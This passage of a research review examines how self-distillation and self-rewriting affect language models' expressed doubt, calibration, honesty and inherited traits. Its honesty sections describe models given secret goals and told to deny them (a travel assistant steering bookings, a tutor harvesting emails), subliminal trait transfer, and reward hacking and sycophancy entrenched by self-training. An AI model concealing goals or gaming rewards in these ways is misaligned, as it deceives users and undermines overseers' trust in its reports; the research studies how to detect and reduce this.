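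Zhang and colleagues also prove that no prediction from the prompt alone can match the aided success rate exactly, and that the best prediction is the unaided rate. The proof assumes that references vary in how much they help, and that the aided rates average out to the unaided one. In practice every reference is a correct solution, so the aided rate and the best prediction of it are both close to 0.98 each time. A model can therefore learn the teacher's confidence easily, but that confidence is wrong for a model that answers without the reference.

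The argument fits self-rewriting well, because the rewrites that pass a correctness check are all correct and can all sound certain. It is less conclusive for on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher reads an answer that the student wrote. If that answer is wrong, a teacher that compares it with the reference could predict a confidence near zero. A student that is right 30% of the time would then be trained toward high confidence 30% of the time and could learn the correct average.

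Such careful teaching is unlikely for two reasons. Qiu and Agarwal found that models with the solution in their prompt rarely flagged errors in partial answers. Also, the demonstration in Zhang and colleagues' published teacher prompt ends with a stated confidence of 1.0, which the teacher can copy. Some of the overconfidence in their experiments may come from copying that number rather than from seeing the solution.

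### How a solution removes expressions of doubt

Kim and colleagues counted ten words that tend to mark doubt in a model's reasoning: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". They had the model answer the 100 problems under four conditions.

| In the model's prompt | Correct | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
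| The problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written from the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, with all its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Much of the fall in doubt words comes from the answers being shorter. At the unaided rate of 14 doubt words per 1,000 tokens, an answer of 1,873 tokens would contain 26. It contained 8.8, or 4.7 per 1,000 tokens, so the rate fell too.

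The second row is probably the closest to an ordinary human demonstration, which gives a solution but not the false starts that led to it. There, the model's success rate more than doubled, but it expressed nearly as much doubt as before. This suggests that rewriting a person's short solution would remove less doubt than the headline figures imply, at least for a model that already reasons at length. The full solutions in the last row were apparently the model's own earlier successes, including thousands of tokens of reasoning.

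### Training on the confident answers

To test whether the missing doubt matters, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct answers it had written with the full solution in its prompt, and another on 800 correct answers written without help. The first set is close to what self-rewriting produces, since the model wrote each answer from a reference and only correct ones were kept. The table gives percentage accuracy on four maths tests.

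| Training answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Written unaided | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Written with the solution | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Training on correct answers therefore severely hurt the model's performance when it had written them with the solution in view. Its scores fell by the largest proportion on the AIME competitions, the hardest of the tests, where a model has the most to gain from noticing a mistake.

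However, the training sets differed in more than expressions of doubt. The unaided answers averaged about 12,000 tokens and the aided ones about 2,000, so the copy trained on the aided answers may have learned to stop early. The unaided answers were also close to what the model would write anyway, so training on them would be expected to change it little. The comparison shows that these aided answers were bad training material, but not how much of the 35-point loss on AIME 2024 came from the missing expressions of doubt.

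Kim and colleagues tested the role of doubt more directly with GRPO, where the model never sees a solution. They capped the advantage of every doubt word at −0.5, so training made doubt words less likely even when the answer was correct. The answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with self-distillation.

Length changed here too, but this time the penalty on doubt words caused the change. "Wait" often begins a second look at an earlier step, so a model that stops writing "wait" also writes less. In that case, the shorter length is part of how the penalty lowers accuracy rather than a rival explanation. Disrupting any frequent word might lower accuracy, so a useful control would penalize ten equally common words unrelated to doubt, but Kim and colleagues don't report one.

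After self-distillation, individual doubt words appeared up to about 12 fewer times per answer on average, while the average change across the whole vocabulary was near zero. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because most words are too rare for their use to fall much.

Token-level measurements give better support because answer length can't explain them. Kim and colleagues computed the KL divergence between the student and the informed teacher at each token of the student's answers. The average was 0.076, but the divergence reached 0.516 at "Hmm" and was above average at every form of the doubt words they examined. The two models' predictions thus differ most at words that signal reconsideration, and training removes that difference.

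### When losing doubt does little harm

On-policy self-distillation had the same effect on maths as training on the aided answers. Kim and colleagues used SDPO, in which the teacher sees a correct solution that the model found earlier. SDPO lowered the reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40% of its original value, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. GPT-5.4 counted an average of 21.4 expressions of doubt per answer in the original model, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO.

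One AIME problem is to count the ways to fill a grid with two rows and three columns with digits, so that the numbers read across the rows add up to 999 and the numbers read down the columns add up to 99. The digits in each column must add up to 9, and those in the top row must add up to 8, which leaves 45 ways. The model trained with SDPO derived both conditions but used only the first when counting, and answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. The GRPO model checked its work several times and answered 45.

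In chemistry, though, self-distillation both shortened answers and improved accuracy. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the problems. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and the test questions are of the same types. Their maths set has about 14,000 distinct problems, and they tested the models on competitions outside it.

They tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, on between 1 and 512 maths problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it scored below GRPO even in training. On competition problems outside the training set, SDPO did worst when trained on the fewest problems, and it scored below the original model even with the full dataset. Removing doubt seems to do little harm when a model keeps getting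 the same kinds of question, so a test on such questions can miss the damage elsewhere.

### Keeping doubt in the reasoning

The simplest remedy, asking the teacher to express doubt, helped only a little. Kim and colleagues told the teacher to solve the problem from scratch and to include as much uncertainty as possible. With the solution still in the prompt, this instruction raised the number of doubt words per answer from 8.8 to 31.4, compared with 182.5 without the solution. A model trained with this prompt did slightly better than one trained with the usual prompt, but its accuracy still fell substantially.

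Showing the teacher less of the solution reduced the harm. When Kim and colleagues removed the reasoning and kept only the short final solution, SDPO lowered accuracy less, though the reasoning model remained below its starting accuracy. Qiu and Agarwal cite a similar finding, that showing the full solution harms models with a thinking mode more than showing only the final answer. Shrestha and Tessier also cite evidence that showing more of the reference can increase the mismatch between teacher and student. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) treats choosing which parts to show, and in what form, as a separate design problem.

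Other methods replace the solution altogether. Robert and Qader describe giving the teacher a rubric, which sets out what a good answer should contain without supplying one. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) lists alternatives including a brief about the problem that the model writes for itself and a provisional solution chosen by agreement among the model's own answers. Neither needs an expert's solution, but the second can be wrong when the model repeatedly makes the same mistake.

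Other methods leave the full solution in the teacher's prompt and correct the teacher's predictions. Robert and Qader report that doubt words stay stable under Purified OPSD, which discounts signals that come only from the reference. According to Qiu and Agarwal, β-OPSD blends the teacher's predictions with those of a model that hasn't seen the solution, while AD-OPSD pulls risky tokens back towards the original model's predictions. If "wait" is one of those tokens, its probability should fall less.

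Kim and colleagues also got better results by keeping the teacher fixed. When the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's, each became more confident as it learned from the other, and accuracy fell further. On Shenfeld and colleagues' tasks, however, a fixed teacher did worse. The best choice may depend on whether the demonstrations teach something new or, as in Kim and colleagues' case, come from the model itself.

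### Stated confidence after self-distillation

A model can write "wait" many times and still end with "I am 95% sure", so hesitant reasoning is not the same as accurate confidence. Zhang and colleagues measured confidence directly by having models state a number between 0 and 1 after each answer. They used Shenfeld and colleagues' on-policy self-distillation to train Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions or tool use. The overconfidence gaps are in percentage points.

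| Model and task | Confidence before | Confidence after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, science | 0.897 | 0.972 | 31.0% | 49.1% | 58.7 | 48.1 |
| Qwen, tool use | 0.971 | 0.996 | 64.7% | 67.6% | 32.4 | 32.0 |
| Olmo, science | 0.831 | 0.882 | 33.8% | 45.2% | 49.3 | 43.0 |
| Olmo, tool use | 0.911 | 0.981 | 54.4% | 67.6% | 36.7 | 30.5 |

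Stated confidence rose in every case, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed. The same was true with SDPO, which left gaps of 12.9, 31.1, 31.9 and 30.5 points. The gap was smaller after training than before in all eight of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, although they write that self-distillation "systematically" worsens overconfidence and expands the gap. Their results do show that the models stayed badly overconfident and became more certain without good reason. Qwen's science answers were wrong about half the time, but its average confidence in them was 97%.

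The claim is better supported on tasks the models weren't trained on. The gaps in the next table are calculated from the reported confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | tool use | science | 58.8 | 59.4 |
| Olmo | tool use | science | 49.3 | 57.4 |
| Qwen | science | tool use | 32.4 | 32.9 |
| Olmo | science | tool use | 36.7 | 37.2 |

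All four gaps widened, but only one by more than a point. In that case, Olmo's confidence in science rose from 0.831 to 0.903 after it trained on tool use, while its accuracy fell from 33.8% to 32.9%. One would expect this if a confident manner carries over to new subjects more readily than skill does.

Confidence can also become useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a correct answer received a strictly higher confidence than an incorrect one. For Qwen on tool use, this fell from 39.6% of pairs to 8.5%, because the model gave nearly every answer a confidence of 1.0 and ties don't count. But the measure improved in two of the four cases. The tool-use percentages are consistent with a test of only 68 questions, where two answers make a difference of about three points.

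Zhang and colleagues compared self-distillation with the untrained models and with forms of reinforcement learning. They didn't train any model on the original demonstrations with ordinary SFT or on a fixed set of rewrites, so their results can't show whether training on rewrites makes a model more overconfident than training on the human answers they replace.

The comparison with GRPO also weakens the case that the reference solution itself causes overconfidence. GRPO models learn from their own answers without seeing a solution, yet their expected calibration error was higher than SDPO's in three of four cases. For Olmo in science, it was 0.353 with GRPO and 0.286 with SDPO. Rewarding correct answers without rewarding accurate confidence seems to be enough to leave a model overconfident.

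### Replacing the stated confidence with a measured one

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), teaches a model its answers and its confidence from different sources. For each training prompt, it works as follows:

1. The student answers eight times without the reference, and a checker marks each answer. The share that are correct is the measured success rate.
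2. The student writes another answer with a stated confidence at the end. The method overwrites that number with the measured rate.
3. The same number replaces the confidence in the demonstration that the teacher sees.
4. Training continues with the usual self-distillation loss.

On a problem that the model solves 30% of the time, eight attempts most often contain two or three correct answers, so the model learns to state 0.25 or 0.375 instead of 1.0. Changing the stated confidence doesn't affect the teacher's guidance on the answer, because the confidence comes after the answer. With four attempts or fewer, the measured rates were too coarse and the models remained overconfident.

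| Model and task | Gap: self-distillation | Gap: CaOPD | ECE: self-distillation | ECE: CaOPD | Accuracy: self-distillation | Accuracy: CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, science | 48.1 | −11.8 | 0.486 | 0.266 | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen, tool use | 32.0 | −0.7 | 0.321 | 0.228 | 67.6% | 70.6% |
| Olmo, science | 43.0 | 8.1 | 0.429 | 0.176 | 45.2% | 44.8% |
| Olmo, tool use | 30.5 | 17.0 | 0.304 | 0.177 | 67.6% | 72.1% |

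CaOPD reduced calibration error in every case with almost no loss of accuracy. Qwen's gap on tool use was only −0.7 points, but its ECE was still 0.228, so it was too confident about some answers and not confident enough about others. In science it became underconfident overall.

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for inaccurate confidence is an older alternative. One such method, RLCR, had about the same calibration error in science as CaOPD combined with SDPO (0.143 versus 0.141 for Qwen, 0.229 versus 0.241 for Olmo). The main advantage of CaOPD there was that the model learned more, with Qwen reaching 80.3% accuracy compared with 65.8% under RLCR.

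Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a general skill that carries over to new tasks, but it carried over unevenly in their tests. After CaOPD training in science, Qwen still stated an average confidence of 0.954 on tool use but got 64.7% right. This 30.7-point gap was barely smaller than the 32.4-point gap before any training. After training on tool use, Qwen was underconfident in science by 10.9 points, while Olmo was overconfident by 37.1.

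In a second version, for tasks without an automatic checker, the model writes one answer with the reference in view, and the method counts how many of the model's unaided answers agree with that answer. Qwen's ECE was only slightly higher with this version, at 0.271 in science and 0.240 on tool use. For Tolvik's birthplace, eight unaided answers, mostly Oslo and Bergen, would be compared with Røros, the answer written with the reference in view, so the target would nearly always be zero. A whole biography would need a separate comparison for each claim.

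The same idea could work with self-rewriting if a measured confidence were added to each rewrite before fine-tuning. But the measured success rate would be out of date once the model had learned the fact. A model that had memorised Røros from the rewrite would also have learned to give that answer no confidence. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by remeasuring the rate during training. CaOPD changes only the confidence number at the end of an answer, so the answer could still state a birthplace without hedging and then give it a confidence of zero.

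### Overconfidence from familiar material

Training only on what a model already knows has its own risk, even if it avoids the fabrication caused by unknown facts and the unjustified certainty caused by borrowed solutions. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) reported this risk in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*. They used the SliCK method to sort questions from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, into ones Llama3-8B knew and ones it didn't. They then built six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known, and fine-tuned the model on each.

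Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose. Making just a fifth of the questions known increased the calibration error, and the pattern held on two other tests the model hadn't trained on. Accuracy showed no such trend. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with three other models, with other datasets and with full fine-tuning as well as LoRA adapters.

They explain it by how fast the model learns. With known questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising. The SFT loss reaches zero only when the correct answer has a probability of 1, so training on a question the model already gets right can only make it more confident. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

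Training on unknown questions also made the model's confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.85 after training on unknown questions. After training on known questions, it was 0.77, and average confidence was above 85% even for wrong answers.

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied models that had become overconfident after training on human preferences. Their method, which centred on further fine-tuning on questions from a specialised field such as medicine, cut calibration error from 14–20% to 2–7%. But they warn that pushing accuracy too high in this way makes good calibration impossible without an extra term in the loss.

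Deleting a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another, so deletion is not a reliable remedy. Wang and colleagues instead keep all the questions and add a penalty for high confidence on those the model currently seems to know. One version uses label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct token to the others, so training no longer pushes the model towards complete certainty. On OpenBookQA this cut the ECE from 11.2% to 2.5% and raised accuracy from 84.8% to 85.6%. Applying the penalty to every question lowered accuracy because it also slowed the learning of new material.

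The method counts a question as known if the model's loss on the answer is below a threshold. Unfamiliar wording also raises the loss, so Wang and colleagues first train the model briefly on the dataset's style. On open-ended questions from HotpotQA, this raised the method's score for separating known from unknown answers from 0.729 to 0.888, where 0.5 is chance. Self-rewriting might help in a similar way by making the wording familiar before the method measures the loss.

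These results are compatible with the finding that unknown facts lead to fabrication, because the two concern different measurements. Wang and colleagues define confidence as the probability a model assigns to its answer, not a number it states, and a model answering a multiple-choice question can't decline. The guesser in the ten-city example is perfectly calibrated by their measure, even though it is nearly always wrong. New material can therefore improve a model's calibration while teaching it to answer questions it should decline.

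This matters for methods such as Recall Rewrite, which train mainly on claims the model can already recall. Material of this kind raised confidence without raising accuracy in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Becker and colleagues measured whether their model's claims were true and how often it refused, but not its confidence in the claims it still made.

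## Effects on honesty and other traits

A model that sincerely repeats a mistake is honest but inaccurate. A model can also give accurate answers while being dishonest about its goals. For example, if a company secretly instructs an AI tutor to collect students' email addresses, the tutor might teach botany without error, then deny having any other goal when a student asks. Its accuracy on botany is not evidence that it would admit to collecting the addresses.

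No published study seems to have measured whether self-rewriting makes a model more or less likely to conceal things. The nearest evidence comes from training models to admit mistakes, and from tests of what a model learns from model-written text besides its content.

### Training a model to admit mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, developed self-report fine-tuning (SRFT), which uses short conversations with two questions. For example, the user asks where Niels Bohr was born, and the model answers either Copenhagen or, wrongly, Aarhus. The user then asks whether that answer was true, and the model truthfully replies "Yes, my previous response was true" or "No, my previous response was false." The training set had 385 questions, each used once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on both replies in each conversation, so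 it learned to give false answers as well as to admit them.

They then tested the model on long tasks in which a system prompt gave it a secret goal and told it not to reveal that goal. A travel assistant, for instance, had to book only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more. Afterwards, the team asked the model whether it had a hidden goal and scored the answers with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

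The F1 score combines precision, the share of admissions that are true, with recall, the share of hidden goals that the model admits to. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal, so its F1 score was 0. After SRFT, its average score was 0.98. Follow-up questions drew out 28% to 100% of the goal's details from the SRFT model, depending on the task, and none from the original.

SRFT changed what the model reported, but the model still completed its hidden goals about as often as before and was no easier for a monitoring model to catch. Its compliance with system prompts that conflicted with the user's instructions also fell, from 72% to 61%. This makes the main result harder to interpret, because a model may reveal a secret out of honesty or because it is less likely to follow the instruction to keep it. Li and colleagues think disobedience contributed but was probably not the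 main cause.

Another of their experiments separates honesty from accuracy. They picked hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. When the training conversations called those answers false and the correct ones true, most of the effect on hidden goals disappeared. Much of it returned when the conversations matched the model's beliefs instead, even though every self-report was then factually wrong. The effect in new situations therefore seems to depend more on training the model to report its beliefs than on training it to report facts.

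### The model's own mistakes or supplied ones

In a 2026 post, Chaurasia, Tan and Li compared training sets that differed only in where the wrong answers came from. They hoped that a model trained to admit its own mistakes would stay accurate, since it would not have to learn new ones. They asked GPT-4.1 each question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, ten times and kept the questions it got right 40% to 80% of the time. One training set used wrong answers that the model had given, and the other used wrong answers that it had never given to the same questions. They made a multiple-choice version with 594 questions and a free-form version with 488.

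Researchers use different names for these answers. Chaurasia and colleagues call supplied mistakes off-policy because GPT-4.1 would not have made them before training, but Li and colleagues call the same kind of mistake on-policy because SRFT trains the model to produce it.

To test the models under pressure, the team took 100 new questions and inserted a right or wrong answer as if the model had given it. The system prompt told the model to argue for that answer and conceal any mistake. The score is

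admission rate after wrong answers − admission rate after right answers

in percentage points, so a model that confesses to everything scores zero. The team also measured errors on short factual questions from SimpleQA that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly.

| Model | Score under pressure to conceal | Errors on questions GPT-4.1 had got right |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | about 5 | 9% |
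| Trained on its own mistakes | 5 | 11% |
| Trained on supplied mistakes | 48 | 48% |
| Original SRFT recipe | – | 43% |

(The two 48s are a coincidence. The post's introduction also puts the original model's error rate at essentially zero, but the results section gives 9%.)

Training on the model's own mistakes preserved its accuracy but did not make it more resistant to this pressure. The two trained models differed only under strong pressure. When not told to conceal anything, all the models reliably admitted wrong answers, and both trained models still did so when told to defend their answers.

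The gap was even larger in tests of hidden goals, in which the models acted as tutors while secretly trying to get the user's email address or send the user to a particular link. The model trained on supplied mistakes had a near-perfect F1 score when asked directly about its goal, and was the only one to reliably reveal it in response to open-ended questions.

The high error rates can be reconciled with Li and colleagues' finding that SRFT did no significant damage on three difficult tests of science, maths and expert knowledge. Short factual questions are much more like the SRFT conversations than those tests are, so a habit of answering wrongly would appear there first. Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that a model trained on supplied mistakes is suitable only for auditing. Li and colleagues had tried using an SRFT copy this way, to answer questions about conversations that the ordinary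 GPT-4.1 had produced. It detected hidden goals slightly less well and recovered fewer details, but still did far better than the original model.

### Why supplied mistakes worked better

Chaurasia and colleagues tested whether a model's own mistakes work less well than supplied ones because the model believes them, so that calling them false teaches it to contradict itself rather than to confess. They used two sets of the model's own mistakes, matched for difficulty, in which its average belief in the wrong answers was 0.13 and 0.65. If belief were the problem, the weakly held mistakes should have worked better, but both sets gave almost the same result on hidden goals, well below supplied mistakes. The test was small and used a single evaluation. It also can't separate the effect of not believing an answer from the effect of the answer's outside source, because supplied answers have a belief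 near zero by construction.

Both trained models rejected unfamiliar wrong answers 89% of the time, which suggests they had not just learned to reject whatever they would normally say. A model with that narrow reflex would reject its own wrong answers but not other people's. The model trained on its own mistakes rejected its own wrong answers more often than the other model did (47% compared with 27%), yet its honesty carried over less.

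Li and colleagues' earlier experiments suggest another possibility, that learning to lie makes a model less truthful and so gives the admissions more to correct. When they trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers without ever admitting them, its accuracy in judging its own answers fell from 99% to 72%. When they trained it only on the admissions, most of the benefit for hidden goals disappeared. A model learns little new lying from its own mistakes, so there would be less to correct. If they are right, the gain in honesty and the loss of accuracy have the same cause, and it may be hard to get the gain without the loss. Supplied mistakes might also weaken obedience to system prompts more, which would raise admissions in any test where the model is told to keep a secret. The 2026 experiment did not test either idea directly.

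All of these results come from one model, mostly with one random seed, and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect its internal activations. They are only indirect evidence about rewriting, because the experiment varies which mistake the model admits, not its wording. For example, "Bohr was born in Aarhus" is the same supplied mistake however it is phrased. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a model's own material is always better for teaching honesty.

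### Traits that pass through a paraphrase

Subliminal learning occurs when a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's text, even though the text is unrelated to that trait. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested this with faithful paraphrases in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, which makes their experiment especially relevant to self-rewriting.

The researchers gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences without changing their meaning. Another model scored each paraphrase for accuracy, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less. When the sentences had nothing to do with animals, they also discarded paraphrases containing words linked to the animal. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, without the system prompt, and asked it about its favourite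 animal. The table shows how much more often this copy named the animal than one trained on paraphrases written without the system prompt.

| Animal | Paraphrases of unrelated sentences | Paraphrases of sentences criticising the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | – |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | – |
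| Wolf | +2.1 points | – |

Training a model on accurate paraphrases of insults about dolphins could therefore make it more favorable toward dolphins. The original sentences can't explain this, because both copies of the model trained on paraphrases of the same sentences. Gisler and colleagues can't rule out subtle differences in meaning, but a second judge found softened or reversed criticism in fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases.

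Self-rewriting has the same structure. In both cases, a model writes with something extra in its prompt and then trains on the result without it:

Paraphrase experiment: write from p(text | sentence, "You love dolphins"), train p(text | sentence)

Self-rewriting: write from p(text | prompt, reference answer, rewriting instruction), train p(text | prompt)

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how the trait gets through. A system prompt shifts the model's internal activations, and they measured the average shift:

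direction = mean activations with the trait prompt − mean activations with a neutral prompt

A student trained on the teacher's text learned a similar shift. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher's activations as it wrote, its text passed on almost none of the trait. The text still passed on the trait when they added the direction to the activations instead of using the system prompt. Their main experiments used number sequences, but they report the same mechanism for code and paraphrases.

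This suggests that self-rewriting could pass on whatever behavior the rewriting prompt induces, though no study has tested it. A bland instruction to use the reference as a guide probably induces little beyond a style of answering. RePO's prompt, which forbids any hint of outside help, is more worrying. If that instruction makes a model generally more secretive, training on the model's rewrites might make the secrecy permanent. Checking the content of the rewrites would not catch this, since every one of them could be accurate.

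### How reliable the transfer is

The effect is easy to disrupt. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) used number sequences to pass a preference for wolves to Qwen2.5-7B. With a LoRA adapter of moderate size, the trained model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers, up from 8.9%. Removing the default system prompt that had been present in training lowered the rate to 12.9%. The preference transferred more weakly with very small and very large adapters, and did not transfer at all with full fine-tuning.

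Calling the effect an artefact of LoRA now seems too strong. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites later work that found transfer with every adapter size once the learning rate and amount of data suited that size. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found transfer when fully fine-tuning a small model.

Tang and colleagues measured how much transfer depends on a shared starting point. They counted a run as showing transfer if the student preferred the animal more than every comparable control did. Transfer occurred in 97% of runs when teacher and student started as the same Pythia model, but in only 19% when they had different initial weights and saw their training data in a different order. The median effect was 35 points with the same starting model and less than one point with different ones. In self-rewriting, the writer and the student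 always start as the same model, which is the most favourable case for transfer.

Keeping the text on-policy doesn't prevent this transfer either. In another experiment, the student wrote all the training text and received only the teacher's probabilities for each token, as in on-policy self-distillation. The student still acquired the preference, and with less training. Removing the animals' names from the loss greatly reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

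### Whether existing traits survive

If text carries its writer's habits, self-rewriting should help a model keep the traits it already has, good or bad. The retention of safety training in Yang and colleagues' experiments fits this prediction, as do Gisler and colleagues' controls. After training on insult paraphrases written without the animal-loving prompt, the model named dolphins in 34.4% of answers, not significantly more than the 31.8% before training. But that model saw the original sentence in its prompt and learned to paraphrase it, whereas self-rewriting trains a model to state the content itself.

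In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait grows when each model in a series trains on text written by the previous one. They gave the first model one of seven traits, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or superstitious optimism. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on its answers, and repeated the process with each new model. The traits usually persisted or faded. When the training text was documents instead of chat answers, traits grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. Roe and colleagues reran several cases of growth with new random seeds, and most did not recur. Traits did grow reliably under preference training that kept updating the same model to favour its latest answers over the original model's.

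In a closer comparison, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gave models bad habits and then trained them on their own text. Training on a single answer to each prompt lowered reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by 7.1 points and sycophancy by 0.7. Training on answers the model wrote after seeing its own draft and an instruction to improve it raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. This second procedure resembles self-rewriting, with a draft in place of the reference answer. The result suggests that the rewriting step can change a trait that plain self-training barely affects. However, results varied widely between runs. Across the paper's methods, sycophancy rose substantially in Llama base models but hardly at all in the instruction-tuned versions, which are the usual starting point for self-rewriting.

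Training on a model's own words tends to preserve its traits, but not always. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences drifted irregularly even when the training text came from a model with no added trait. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found that many rounds of self-distillation could weaken a model's refusals even when the added context was harmless.

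### Human advice and guided rewrites

A model fine-tuned on human demonstrations can also pick up traits from them. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on advice people had posted online. About three-quarters of the original model's replies were reassuring, while the human replies varied more between comfort, challenge and practical help. Training on the human replies restored this variety but also made the fine-tuned models harsher. When the human reply was a constructive challenge, 57% to 68% of these models' replies were cynical. In a blinded study, raters preferred the fine-tuned models to the original only about a quarter of the time.

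Habits learned in fine-tuning can spread beyond the subject of the training data. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field and found that the rate of bad answers there predicted the rate in other fields fairly well. Changing the learning rate or the length of training reduced the spread mostly by making the model learn less of the trait.

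Kumar and colleagues then had the model write several replies of its own. For half of them, the prompt included a summary of the likely reasoning behind the human reply. They trained the model on the reply whose approach was closest to the human's. The table shows how often each model challenged the person asking, split by whether a judge thought the situation called for it.

| Training | Challenged when warranted | Challenged when not warranted |
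|---|---|---|
| Human replies (three versions) | 53–56% | 12–15% |
| Guided replies by the model | 39.5% | 4.5% |
| Guided replies, then reinforcement learning for quality | 51.0% | 6.4% |

Training on human replies also lowered scores by 23 points on IFEval and 18 on GSM8K, while no method that used model-written replies changed either score by more than 3 points. Raters liked the model trained on guided replies about as much as the original. After the added reinforcement learning, they expected its advice to help more in the long term but also rated it slightly more harmful.

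This experiment is the best available evidence that a model can learn a person's approach without picking up their tone. But the guided replies were not faithful paraphrases. The model could change the advice as well as the wording, and the team selected which replies to train on, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from wording alone.
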